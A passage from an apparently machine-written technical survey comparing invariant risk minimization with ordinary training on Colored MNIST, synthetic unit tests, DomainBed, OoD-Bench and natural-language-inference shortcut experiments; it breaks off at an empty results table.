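One experiment varied the gap between the two training values of β while keeping their average at 0.2. IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as there was any gap, did better than chance once the gap reached 0.05, and came close to the grayscale model's 70.6% at larger gaps. In the exact theory, any gap is enough. With 25,000 images per environment, a gap of 0.05 is about 14 standard errors, so the data contain ample evidence that colour is unstable. The weak results at small gaps therefore probably come more from how IRMv1 uses this evidence than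 from a shortage of images.

Zhou and colleagues report a similar pattern on other synthetic data. Both methods improved as the differences between environments grew, and IRM gained more accuracy on the worst group. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) treats limited variety in the training environments as a main weakness of IRMv1 and tries to compensate by extrapolating the penalty beyond them.

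Adding environments did not help IRMv1. When Choe and colleagues spread 2, 3, 5 or 10 values of β evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, it scored 70.1%, 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.4%, respectively. This agrees with the proof that two values of β are enough. They suggest that the slight decline, which was not significant, came from the smaller average gap between environments. Each environment also had fewer images, since the total stayed at 50,000.

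The next experiment made the stable feature less stable by giving the training environments different amounts of label noise, while keeping the average at 25%. IRMv1 was more robust to small differences than scalar IRM is in theory. With a noise gap of 0.05, it scored 70.4%, compared with 66.2% when the noise was equal. When the noise gap reached 0.1, the same as the gap in β, accuracy was close to 50%. Digit and colour are then equally unstable, so the environments can't be used to identify colour as the shortcut. With larger gaps, accuracy fell towards ERM's. IRMv1 thus seems to rely on whichever feature varies less, which is useful only if that feature also stays stable at test time.

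With a separate colour for each class, IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 67.6% with two classes to 62.0% with five and 58.6% with ten, while the grayscale model stayed at about 72%. IRMv1 was still much more accurate than ERM, which scored 41.0% with five classes and 39.2% with ten.

Choe and colleagues also applied the design to text. They took sentences labelled by sentiment, flipped 25% of the labels, and added a full stop or an exclamation mark that agreed with the label as often as colour does in Colored MNIST. When the punctuation cue was reversed, ERM scored 30.4% and IRMv1 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the cue (61.5%). But they again used the reversed test set to help choose the settings, and it contained only about 290 sentences.

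In 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues tested text classifiers on a dataset in which an actor cue goes with the label. They report accuracy separately for three kinds of test example, averaged over three runs:

| Test examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM scored about 4 points lower than ERM on texts without the cue and about 10 points higher where the cue was misleading. A single average over all three kinds of text would hide most of this difference, because ERM's gains where the cue helps offset part of its losses where the cue misleads. Colored MNIST's usual test favours IRM instead, because it uses only an environment where colour is mostly wrong and so leaves out the accuracy IRM loses when the correlation holds.

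### Limits of the design

Colored MNIST is good for finding out why a method fails, because the researcher knows which feature is stable, how accurately it can predict the label and, from the grayscale model, how much of that accuracy a network can reach. A success is harder to interpret, because the method may depend on convenient properties of the dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in every environment. Methods that match the distribution of features within each class could therefore solve the task as well as IRM in principle, although they would fail if the mix of digits changed.

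IRM itself can perform poorly when these properties change. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gave the two training environments different proportions of low and high digits. Label noise was 25% throughout, so the digit's relationship to the label remained stable in the sense that IRM requires. The paper still suggests that IRM cannot learn a useful representation when the environments' features are completely misaligned.

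*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) gradually changed how colour depends on label and environment, from the original pattern to that of a harder dataset called CMNIST+. IRM's accuracy fell steadily as the pattern changed. The paper attributes IRM's success on the original dataset to the similarity of its two training environments. Choe and colleagues found that a larger gap between environments helps, but they enlarged only the gap in β, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, mixed 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, even with the original IRM code, while a grayscale model worked perfectly.

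A classifier's worst-case error can also be higher than its error at β = 0.9. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimated the highest error rate that each classifier could have if the relation between colour and label changed. It was about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, all worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

IRM's advantage also depends on the chosen values of α and β. It ranges from 50 points in the 2019 experiment to slightly less than zero when the labels have no noise. Colored MNIST cannot show which of these cases a real dataset resembles.

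## Experiments on richer synthetic problems

Colored MNIST encodes the two bits in images, but it still has a single shortcut, two almost identical training environments, and a stable feature with 25% noise. Other synthetic problems change these properties, but the researcher still knows which features are stable.

### Ten inputs instead of two

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed six small problems that any method for ignoring shortcuts should be able to solve. Three of its five authors also co-wrote the IRM paper. Each problem has ten inputs, five stable and five spurious, and three training environments with 10,000 examples each.

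The regression problem extends the IRM paper's Gaussian example to ten inputs, with a noise variance of 0.1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the environment.

In the cow and camel problem, the animal determines the label, and the background agrees with the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples. In two-bit terms, the environments are (0, 0.05), (0, 0.03) and (0, 0.01). However, the animal inputs are a hundred times smaller than the background inputs, and the share of cows varies from 30% to 70%.

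In the small-margin problem, the stable inputs separate the two classes by a narrow gap that is the same in every environment. The spurious inputs separate them by a wider gap, but in a direction that changes from one environment to the next.

Each problem also has a scrambled version, which applies the same random rotation to the ten inputs in every environment. Every input then mixes stable and spurious features, so a method can't succeed just by picking the right five inputs.

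Aubin and colleagues test a predictor by shuffling the spurious features among the test examples. The features keep their usual values but no longer carry information about the label, much as X2 carries none when β = 0.5. An oracle trained with ERM on shuffled data provides the best achievable score.

They compared ERM and IRMv1 with two other methods. IGA penalises differences between the environments' gradients, and ANDMask updates a weight only if most environments agree on the direction of the change. The table shows test errors averaged over the three environments (squared error for regression, error rate for the rest):

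| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | ANDMask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Regression, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cow and camel | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Cow and camel, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Small margin, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

Only IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the oracle, and only on regression.

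The cow and camel result is the most surprising from a two-bit point of view, because at α = 0 even ERM should ignore the background. IRMv1's error rates in the three environments were 43%, 50% and 42%, exactly what we would expect from a rule that copies the shuffled background. Aubin and colleagues explain that the animal inputs are so small that a predictor relying on them alone needs very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach.

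Model selection may have contributed to the failures. Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random settings per method and kept the one with the lowest error on unshuffled validation data from the training environments. This rule can favour a model that uses the shortcut, as it can with Colored MNIST.

### More shortcuts need more environments

In the two-bit model, two environments with different values of β are enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how the number of environments needed changes when there are several spurious features. In its model, each feature is Gaussian, and its mean has opposite signs in the two classes. The means of the stable features are the same in every environment, but the means of the spurious features vary.

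Suppose there are two spurious features. Among positive examples, they average 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in the other, with noise of variance 1. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 in both, so the sum looks like a stable feature in the training data.

Another version of the problem adds a truly stable feature that averages 1 and has the same noise. A predictor that uses only this feature is wrong 16% of the time. A predictor that also uses the sum is wrong about 1% of the time in both training environments, so it scores better under IRM. If the spurious averages then change to −1 and −2, this predictor is wrong 93% of the time.

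A third training environment where both spurious features average 2 would expose the problem, because their sum averages 4 there. No other combination of the two features has the same average in all three environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear representations, IRM finds the stable predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, apart from rare coincidences. With the same number of environments or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training loss than the stable one. A predictor that uses only spurious features can even have a lower training error rate than the stable one.

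This rule requires two environments for one spurious dimension, the same number as in the two-bit model, and more than a thousand for a thousand spurious dimensions. Even the infinite data that the theorem assumes can't make up for having too few environments.

The small-margin problem follows a similar pattern. Aubin and colleagues varied the number of environments from two to ten and found that IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the oracle's performance with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. IRMv1 did as well on the scrambled version, but ANDMask failed. On the cow and camel problem, both methods did worse than ERM when the number of environments varied.

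### When the input reveals the environment

In the two-bit model, all four combinations of inputs occur in every environment, so IRM can always compare the average label for the same input across environments. This comparison becomes impossible if the inputs reveal which environment they came from.

To see why, suppose the two-bit model has a third input that identifies the environment, like a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray, and a predictor is trained on (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). The predictor can use the third input to apply the best rule for each environment, which follows X2 in both cases. Each combination of the three inputs occurs in only one environment, so the average label for a given combination can't differ between environments. The predictor is therefore invariant by definition, and it has the lowest possible training loss. But it errs 90% of the time at (0.25, 0.9)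 if it treats the new environment like either of the old ones.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that something similar can happen without an explicit name. They define a large ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment. Their predictor uses only the stable features inside these balls and the ERM solution everywhere else.

With many spurious dimensions, almost all training examples fall inside the balls. For 100 dimensions and balls of a suitable size, the theorem implies that at most about 4 training examples in a million fall outside. The IRM penalty is therefore tiny. Nearly all examples from a sufficiently different test environment fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough in that environment, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

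This theorem shows that such a predictor exists, so a very low penalty in training guarantees little about performance in distant environments. It does not establish whether training would find that predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar methods.

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* tests a related idea on networks trained on CMNIST+. In one training environment, 90% of the images have label 1, and most of these are green. In the other, 10% have label 1, and most of these are blue. Images with label 0 are mostly red in both. In each case, the main colour has probability ρ, and the other two colours share the remaining probability equally. In the test environment, the labels are balanced, and red mostly indicates label 1.

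Colour now helps a network guess the environment, and the environment predicts the label well. At ρ = 0.9, predicting the label from colour is 92.5% accurate in training and 20% accurate at test. Guessing the environment from colour and then the label from the environment is 88% accurate in training and 35% at test. Predicting the label from the digit is 75% accurate in both.

The paper proposes to combine IRM with distribution matching, which penalises a representation if its distribution within a class differs between environments. The test accuracies, with matching done by adversarial training, were:

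| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

Matching improved on IRM at the two lower values of ρ but not at 0.9. Matching alone fails because the proportion of red images within each class is the same in both training environments, so it does not rule out redness as a shortcut.

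The paper attributes IRM's decline to networks that recognise the environment and so avoid the penalty. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks because colour only partly reveals the environment. At ρ = 0.9, 99% of the green images in the first environment have label 1, compared with 10% in the second, so full IRM could still detect that colour is unstable.

The digit isn't stable in IRM's sense either. If it matches the label 75% of the time within each class, as the paper's accuracies suggest, an image whose digit indicates label 1 has that label 96% of the time in the first environment and 25% of the time in the second, because the label frequencies differ. IRM may therefore score poorly partly because there is no stable feature for it to use.

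### When an information bottleneck helps

IRM also did badly on the cow and camel problem, where a stable feature determines the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) explains the failure using the two-bit model with α = 0.

As long as X2 is +1 or −1, the predictor X1 + 0.5·X2 has the correct sign for all four inputs, so no environment gives a reason to reject it, however many are added. But if the background becomes three times as strong at test time, so that X2 is +3 or −3, the predictor misclassifies every input where X1 and X2 have opposite signs.

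An information bottleneck favours predictors whose output carries less information about the input. The predictor X1 + 0.5·X2 takes four values, and if the inputs agree 90% of the time, its output carries 1.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for X1 alone. Both predictors classify the training data perfectly, so the bottleneck selects X1.

The information bottleneck alone doesn't work when the stable feature is noisy. At (0.25, 0.1), X1 and X2 each carry 1 bit, and X2 predicts the label better. The bottleneck then doesn't favor X1, but the IRM condition does, so Ahuja and colleagues combine the two. In practice, they use the output's variance in place of its information content and add that variance to the IRMv1 objective.

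For linear models with a fully informative stable feature, the information bottleneck can provably succeed where ERM and IRM fail. In regression problems where the spurious features carry extra information about the target, IRM can succeed with or without the bottleneck, but the bottleneck fails without IRM.

The guarantee for classification requires the stable features to stay within the range seen in training. Otherwise, several boundaries may separate the training examples equally well but classify new ones differently, and no algorithm can determine which is right. Linear regression avoids this problem because the slope of the stable relation can be extended beyond the training range.

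Ahuja and colleagues tested this on the unit tests, with the following error rates:

| Problem | Environments | ERM | ERM + bottleneck | IRM | IRM + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and camel | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Cow and camel, scrambled | 3 | 45% | 0% | 45% | 6% |
| Cow and camel | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% |
| Small margin | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Small margin | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% |

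Adding the bottleneck to ERM nearly solved the cow and camel problem, but adding it to IRM failed once there were six environments. The two penalties therefore combine less reliably in practice than in the theory. On the small-margin problem, IRM needed the extra environments, and the bottleneck made its results slightly worse.

The results on two versions of Colored MNIST are similar. Where the digit carries all the available information about the label, adding the bottleneck raised ERM's accuracy from 60% to 72% and IRM's from 61% to 72%. On the original version, the bottleneck raised ERM's accuracy from 17% to only 50%, which a network could also reach by ignoring the image. IRM reached 67% without the bottleneck and 68% with it.

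### Why training keeps a shortcut it does not need

The exact calculation at α = 0 describes where training should end, but not how long it takes to get there. Nagarajan and colleagues studied the course of training, again starting from the four possible inputs of the two-bit model.

Suppose X1 always equals the label and X2 agrees with it 90% of the time. Train a linear predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2 with the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss here. The training loss is

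e^(−w1) · (0.9·e^(−w2) + 0.1·e^(w2))

The second factor is smallest when w2 = ½·ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.10. Gradient descent therefore moves w2 towards 1.10 and leaves it there, while w1 keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. The ratio w2/w1 is about 0.17 after 1,000 units of time and still 0.08 after 1,000,000. Halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew and prove a similar result for a wider class of problems. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so the majority pulls the predictor towards the shortcut. Once most examples have a low loss, the gradients are too small to undo this quickly.

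In the four-input problem, w1 is always larger than w2, so the predictor classifies every input correctly even if the correlation reverses. The leftover weight on X2 matters only if X2 is larger at test time or if the user relies on the probabilities. It can do more harm when some examples have weak stable features.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates add no new information about the images, but networks trained on the unbalanced data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

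A geometric skew can make a linear classifier rely on a shortcut even with unlimited training time. A classifier trained this way on data it can separate perfectly eventually reaches the maximum-margin solution, which separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. When the stable part of the input has many dimensions, fitting more examples takes larger weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most examples and the stable features mainly to correct the minority that the shortcut gets wrong.

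The shortcut gets more weight when fitting the minority alone takes much smaller weights than fitting every training example. If the weights for the minority are only 1/25 as large, then by the theorem the weight on the shortcut is at least 0.6, when weights are scaled so that every training example has a margin of at least 1. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which changes the predicted class of examples close to the boundary. The two-bit model has no such skew because the stable feature has the same value for all examples in a class, so fitting more of them doesn't require larger weights.

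Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed that linear classifiers for handwritten digits need larger weights to fit more images. As the spurious correlation in the training data grew stronger, the maximum-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily on data where that correlation was reversed. They also proved that without either skew, linear models trained by gradient descent don't rely on the shortcut in these easy tasks.

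One of their experiments goes beyond correlation shift. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no relation between tint and label. When every test image was green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between the colour channels. A dataset can therefore contain a shortcut even if the altered property is unrelated to the label.

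Adding the bottleneck can also remove a shortcut faster. For a similar four-input problem with 90% agreement, Ahuja and colleagues calculate that the variance penalty brings the ratio of the weights below 0.001, while ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09 after the same amount of time.

### Learning both features at once

By the two-bit rule, ERM follows the more reliable input, which might suggest that a network learns nothing about the other. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) examines this by modelling how features develop when the training environments are (α, β₁) and (α, β₂).

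ERM provably learns both features at the same time. If the average of β₁ and β₂ is below α, the spurious feature dominates throughout training. The same comparison determines which input the exact ERM solution follows, so the pooling rule also describes the learning process here.

The network also learns the stable feature if that feature is reasonably predictive. The paper uses this to explain why retraining only the last layer on a small unbiased dataset often works well, since the earlier layers already represent the stable feature. A network that fails when a correlation reverses may therefore need a new final classifier more than new features, though training that classifier still requires unbiased data.

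### Finding the stable directions

In the two-bit model, the stable feature is one of two inputs. Zhou and colleagues analyse how hard the stable feature is to find when it could lie in any direction. Their model has d Gaussian features that contain a k-dimensional stable part. The label depends linearly on this part in the same way in every environment.

The smallest achievable squared error in locating the stable part is proportional to

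k(d − k) / (n·|E|)

where n is the number of examples per environment and |E| is the number of environments. The numerator counts the parameters that specify the stable part. With d = 2 and k = 1 there is just one, the angle of a line. With d = 20 and k = 4 there are 64.

This bound holds only if the environments differ enough. When the label drives the shifts, the data needed grow as 1/γ², where γ is the difference between environments. Reducing γ from 0.6 to 0.1 would therefore require 36 times as much data for the same accuracy.

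The environments must also differ in enough directions. Zhou and colleagues' main condition for identifying the stable part requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM. Fewer environments may be enough with additional structure.

Diversity also mattered in the simulations. With four environments and 20 features, four of them stable, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features identified from 20% to 100%. Picking four features at random would identify 20% on average. In other simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

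The theory's bound assumes that the data clearly distinguish the true stable part from others close to it, an assumption that Zhou and colleagues do not prove in general. The model is linear and Gaussian, so the formula doesn't give the amount of data a deep network would need.

The image experiments are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST with γ = 0, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61%, compared with 54% for ERM. The environments are identical at this setting, so they contain no evidence about which feature is stable, and the exact theory predicts no difference. The gain must come from something other than detecting an unstable correlation, such as tuning or a side effect of the penalty on training.

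### Which two-bit conclusions survive

The pooling rule for ERM holds up better than the guarantees for IRM, which require that there is a single spurious dimension and that the same inputs occur in every environment.

| Addition | Two-bit conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Several spurious features | Two environments are enough for IRM | Only as a special case: linear IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions |
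| Inputs that reveal the environment | An invariant predictor in training stays invariant when β changes | No |
| Many-dimensional inputs with a noiseless stable feature | ERM ignores the shortcut | No, because of geometric skew |
| Limited training time | ERM gives the shortcut no weight at α = 0 | No, but with only four inputs its decisions still follow X1 |
| Features that develop during training | The shortcut dominates if the average β is below α | Yes, although the network also learns the stable feature |
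| Stable features in unknown directions | Larger differences between environments reduce the data needed | Yes, if the environments differ in enough directions |

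## Comparisons across benchmarks: do toy results carry over?

IRM's lead over ordinary training (ERM) on Colored MNIST would matter more if it also appeared on datasets that weren't built around a shortcut. From 2020 onwards, several groups tested the same methods on many datasets, and most of the lead disappeared. It is still unclear how much of this is due to the methods and how much to the datasets.

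### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under identical conditions. Domain generalization means learning from several environments, or "domains", to predict in a new one. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST consist of digits, and each environment in Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle. The other five (VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) consist of photographs and other pictures. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

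In each run, they trained on all the environments but one and tested on the one left out. Every method got 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They chose among the 20 settings in three ways:

- Training-domain validation keeps the settings that score best on held-back images from the training environments.
- Leave-one-domain-out holds out each training environment in turn, keeps the settings with the best average score on the held-out ones, and retrains on all of them.
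- Test-domain validation keeps the settings that score best on images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it for comparison but don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

The table shows test accuracy on Colored MNIST and the average over the five picture datasets, calculated from the results for each:

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Pictures, ERM | Pictures, IRM |
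|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0% | 51.8% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Test-domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

IRM clearly beats ERM only on Colored MNIST, and only when the settings are chosen using data from the test domain (test-domain validation). Under that rule, this one result puts IRM slightly ahead on average over all seven datasets, by 69.2% to 68.9%. On the picture datasets, IRM trails ERM largely because of DomainNet. Without DomainNet, the two methods are almost level under training-domain validation. None of the other seven methods did much better than IRM, and the best average under every selection rule was within one point of ERM's.

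The Colored MNIST scores are averages over three test environments, and the two-bit model explains ERM's 52.0% well. When the test environment has β = 0.9, ERM trains on β = 0.1 and 0.2, so it relies on colour and should score 10%. In the other two cases, the training data include the reversed environment (β = 0.9) and the average β is 0.5 or 0.55, so ERM should rely on the digit and score 75%. The three predictions average 53.3%.

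Leave-one-domain-out may do so badly here because a network trained only on an ordinary environment does worse than chance on the reversed one, and vice versa. The rule then favours settings that leave the network having learned almost nothing. If such a network scores 50% in two test environments and a network that follows colour scores 10% in the third, the average is 36.7%, which is close to both measured scores.

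Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their version of ERM beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspected that the improvement came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts) and careful tuning. Some of the earlier gains credited to special methods may therefore have come from comparisons with weak baselines. They did not rule out that other methods could improve on ERM.

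They also pointed out that the environment in Colored MNIST changes which label goes with an image, while in the other datasets it changes what the images look like but probably not how they should be labelled. If that is right, the other datasets exhibit covariate shift, under which Ahuja and colleagues proved that ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor. The two methods' similar performance on the photographs is then roughly what the theory predicts.

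### Measuring the kind of shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned this difference into something one can measure. They look at the features of an input that are not stable and compare their distribution in training, p, with their distribution at test time, q. Some values z of these features occur in only one of the two distributions, like the beach in the example of the cow. These make up the diversity shift:

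diversity shift = ½ × Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

Other values occur in both but go with different labels, and these make up the correlation shift:

correlation shift = ½ × Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

where the last sum runs over the labels y. For continuous features, the sums over z become integrals. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

In the two-bit model, the diversity shift is zero, because both values of X2 occur in every environment. Each value has probability ½, so the correlation shift for X2 reduces to the difference between the two values of β. This gives an exact answer against which to check the estimates for real images. To get those, Ye and colleagues train a network to guess which environment an image and its label came from, and then estimate how the features it has learned are distributed. With β = 0.1 in training, they got these values on Colored MNIST:

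| Test β | Exact correlation shift, colour alone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The estimates were somewhat low but in the right order, and the estimated diversity shift was zero throughout. When Ye and colleagues coloured the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated diversity shift rose to 0.93 and the correlation shift was zero.

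Most of the existing datasets turned out to have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 (microscope images of tissue) have mostly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and a modified version of CelebA (photographs of celebrities) have mostly correlation shift. DomainBed's picture datasets were therefore a poor test of methods meant for changing correlations, and Ye and colleagues ran 16 methods on both groups. The accuracies of three of them were:

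| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 29.9% | 60.2% | 56.3% |
| CelebA | Correlation | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| NICO | Correlation | 72.1% | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Office-Home | Diversity | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Terra Incognita | Diversity | 42.6% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.1% |

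The kind of shift alone doesn't explain IRM's lead over ERM. IRM leads by almost 10 points on average over the three correlation-shift datasets (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO), but trails by an average of 0.3 points without Colored MNIST.

The ranking of the other methods also depends on Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues gave a method one point for each dataset on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtracted a point for each on which it trailed ERM by more than that. Only V-REx and group DRO had a positive total on correlation shift. Both earned their single point on Colored MNIST and were indistinguishable from ERM on CelebA and NICO.

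Model selection is unlikely to explain the poor results on CelebA, since Ye and colleagues used test data to choose the models for both CelebA and Colored MNIST. They concluded that the methods of the time were largely vulnerable to spurious correlations. They also warned that the size of a shift doesn't indicate how hard a dataset is. A large correlation shift means that some feature's relation to the label has changed, but not that ERM relies on that feature, or that the change can be detected from the training environments.

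### From a planted cue to a natural one

Separate datasets differ in many ways at once. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, instead used a single task and made it more natural in steps. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis.

A toy version of the natural language inference task replaced the sentences with single letters. The premise implied the hypothesis if the letters matched, and an extra letter served as the shortcut. In training, 25% of the labels were flipped, and the extra letter agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The training environments were therefore (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1), much as in Colored MNIST. At test time, the extra letter was always wrong and the labels had no noise. A small network behaved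 just as the two-bit model predicts. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% at test, and IRM scored 75.4% and 100%.

Next, they took SNLI, a large collection of real sentence pairs, and put a marker in front of each hypothesis. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They trained BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. In the last step, they used shortcuts that SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, already contain. Some hypotheses give away the answer on their own, often through a word like "not", and the first sentence more often implies the second when the two share many words.

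The table shows the scores on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer:

| Text | Shortcut | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Planted letter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SNLI | Planted marker | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI | Wording of the hypothesis | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MNLI | Shared words (F1 score) | 62.7% | 64.1% |

IRM's gain falls from 100 points to about 4, then to 2.5 and 1.5. The last two gains are at most about as large as the variation between IRM runs with different random seeds.

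ERM accounts for most of the drop between the first two rows. A version of BERT trained without the planted markers scored about 90%, while the marker was right only 80% of the time. In two-bit terms, the error rates are about 0.1 for the stable feature and 0.2 for the shortcut, so ERM should mostly follow the text, and it did. This left IRM less to correct. On the misleading examples, the model without markers scored 88.9%, almost 10 points above ERM, and IRM recovered only 4.3 of those points.

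Dranker and colleagues found that IRM needs a strong shortcut, a large training set, and a shortcut that is present in most examples. The last condition has no counterpart in the two-bit model, where every example has an X2. In the real data, the wording of the hypothesis was informative in about 82% of examples and word overlap in about 52%. With less data, ERM usually beat IRM on the natural shortcuts, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy even in training, much like the zero predictor in the theory.

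Even the last step was partly artificial, because Dranker and colleagues had to construct the environments. They trained a separate model on only the shortcut, used its predictions to sort the examples into those where the shortcut helped and those where it misled, and mixed these so that the shortcut was right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In SNLI, human annotators also agreed with each other much less often on the examples where the shortcut misled. This means the stable feature was noisier on those examples, so α was not constant, and some of the errors on them are unrelated to the shortcut.

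The gains did not extend to two datasets that other researchers had built to expose the same kinds of shortcut. IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts in those datasets differ from the ones their own environments varied. However, a 2026 experiment on text by Grunenwald and colleagues found a larger gain of 10 points.

### Label noise and memorisation

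Colored MNIST also has 25% label noise. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) asked whether methods such as IRM beat ERM on this dataset because they handle wrong labels better.

Their theory concerns a linear classifier with so many inputs that it can memorise individual training examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the stable feature always indicates the true label, and the shortcut agrees with the true label in 99% of cases. To fit the training data perfectly, a classifier that uses the stable feature needs to memorise nothing, while one that uses the shortcut must memorise the 10 exceptions. Now flip 25% of the labels. The stable classifier must memorise 250 examples and the shortcut classifier 255, so the stable feature's advantage has halved. In general, the shortcut requires

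n·(1 − γ)·(1 − 2η)

more memorised examples, where n is the number of examples, γ is how often the shortcut agrees with the true label, and η is the share of flipped labels.

Memorising an example requires extra weight, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Qiao and Low assume that using the stable feature requires larger weights than using the shortcut. They prove that if this difference is greater than the weight needed for the shortcut classifier's extra memorisation, the shortcut classifier has smaller weights overall. Noise makes this more likely, and more data makes it less likely.

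This mechanism differs from the one in the two-bit model because the shortcut follows the true label. It therefore adds no information once the stable feature is known, and ERM would ignore it with unlimited data. In Colored MNIST, the colour is based on the label after the flip, so ERM would use it even with unlimited data.

IRMv1 resists memorisation because its penalty reverses the direction of training once a prediction becomes too confident. V-REx has a similar effect, while group DRO only slows memorisation down. Qiao and Low confirmed this on Colored MNIST with up to 25% noise. ERM kept up with the other methods near zero noise, but fell further behind IRM and V-REx as noise increased. After four times as much training at 25% noise, ERM and group DRO had memorised the wrong labels, but IRM and V-REx largely had not. The experiment does not show how much of IRM's lead comes from resisting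 memorisation, because raising the noise also makes the digit less reliable than the colour, which is enough to make ERM rely on colour even without memorisation.

On real images the advantage was gone. Qiao and Low added 10% label noise to Waterbirds, the set of birds on land and water backgrounds, and to CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour and the shortcut is gender. For each dataset they made a version with two environments that contain different shares of the examples that contradict the shortcut. The worst-group accuracies were:

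| Method | Waterbirds, no noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, no noise | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
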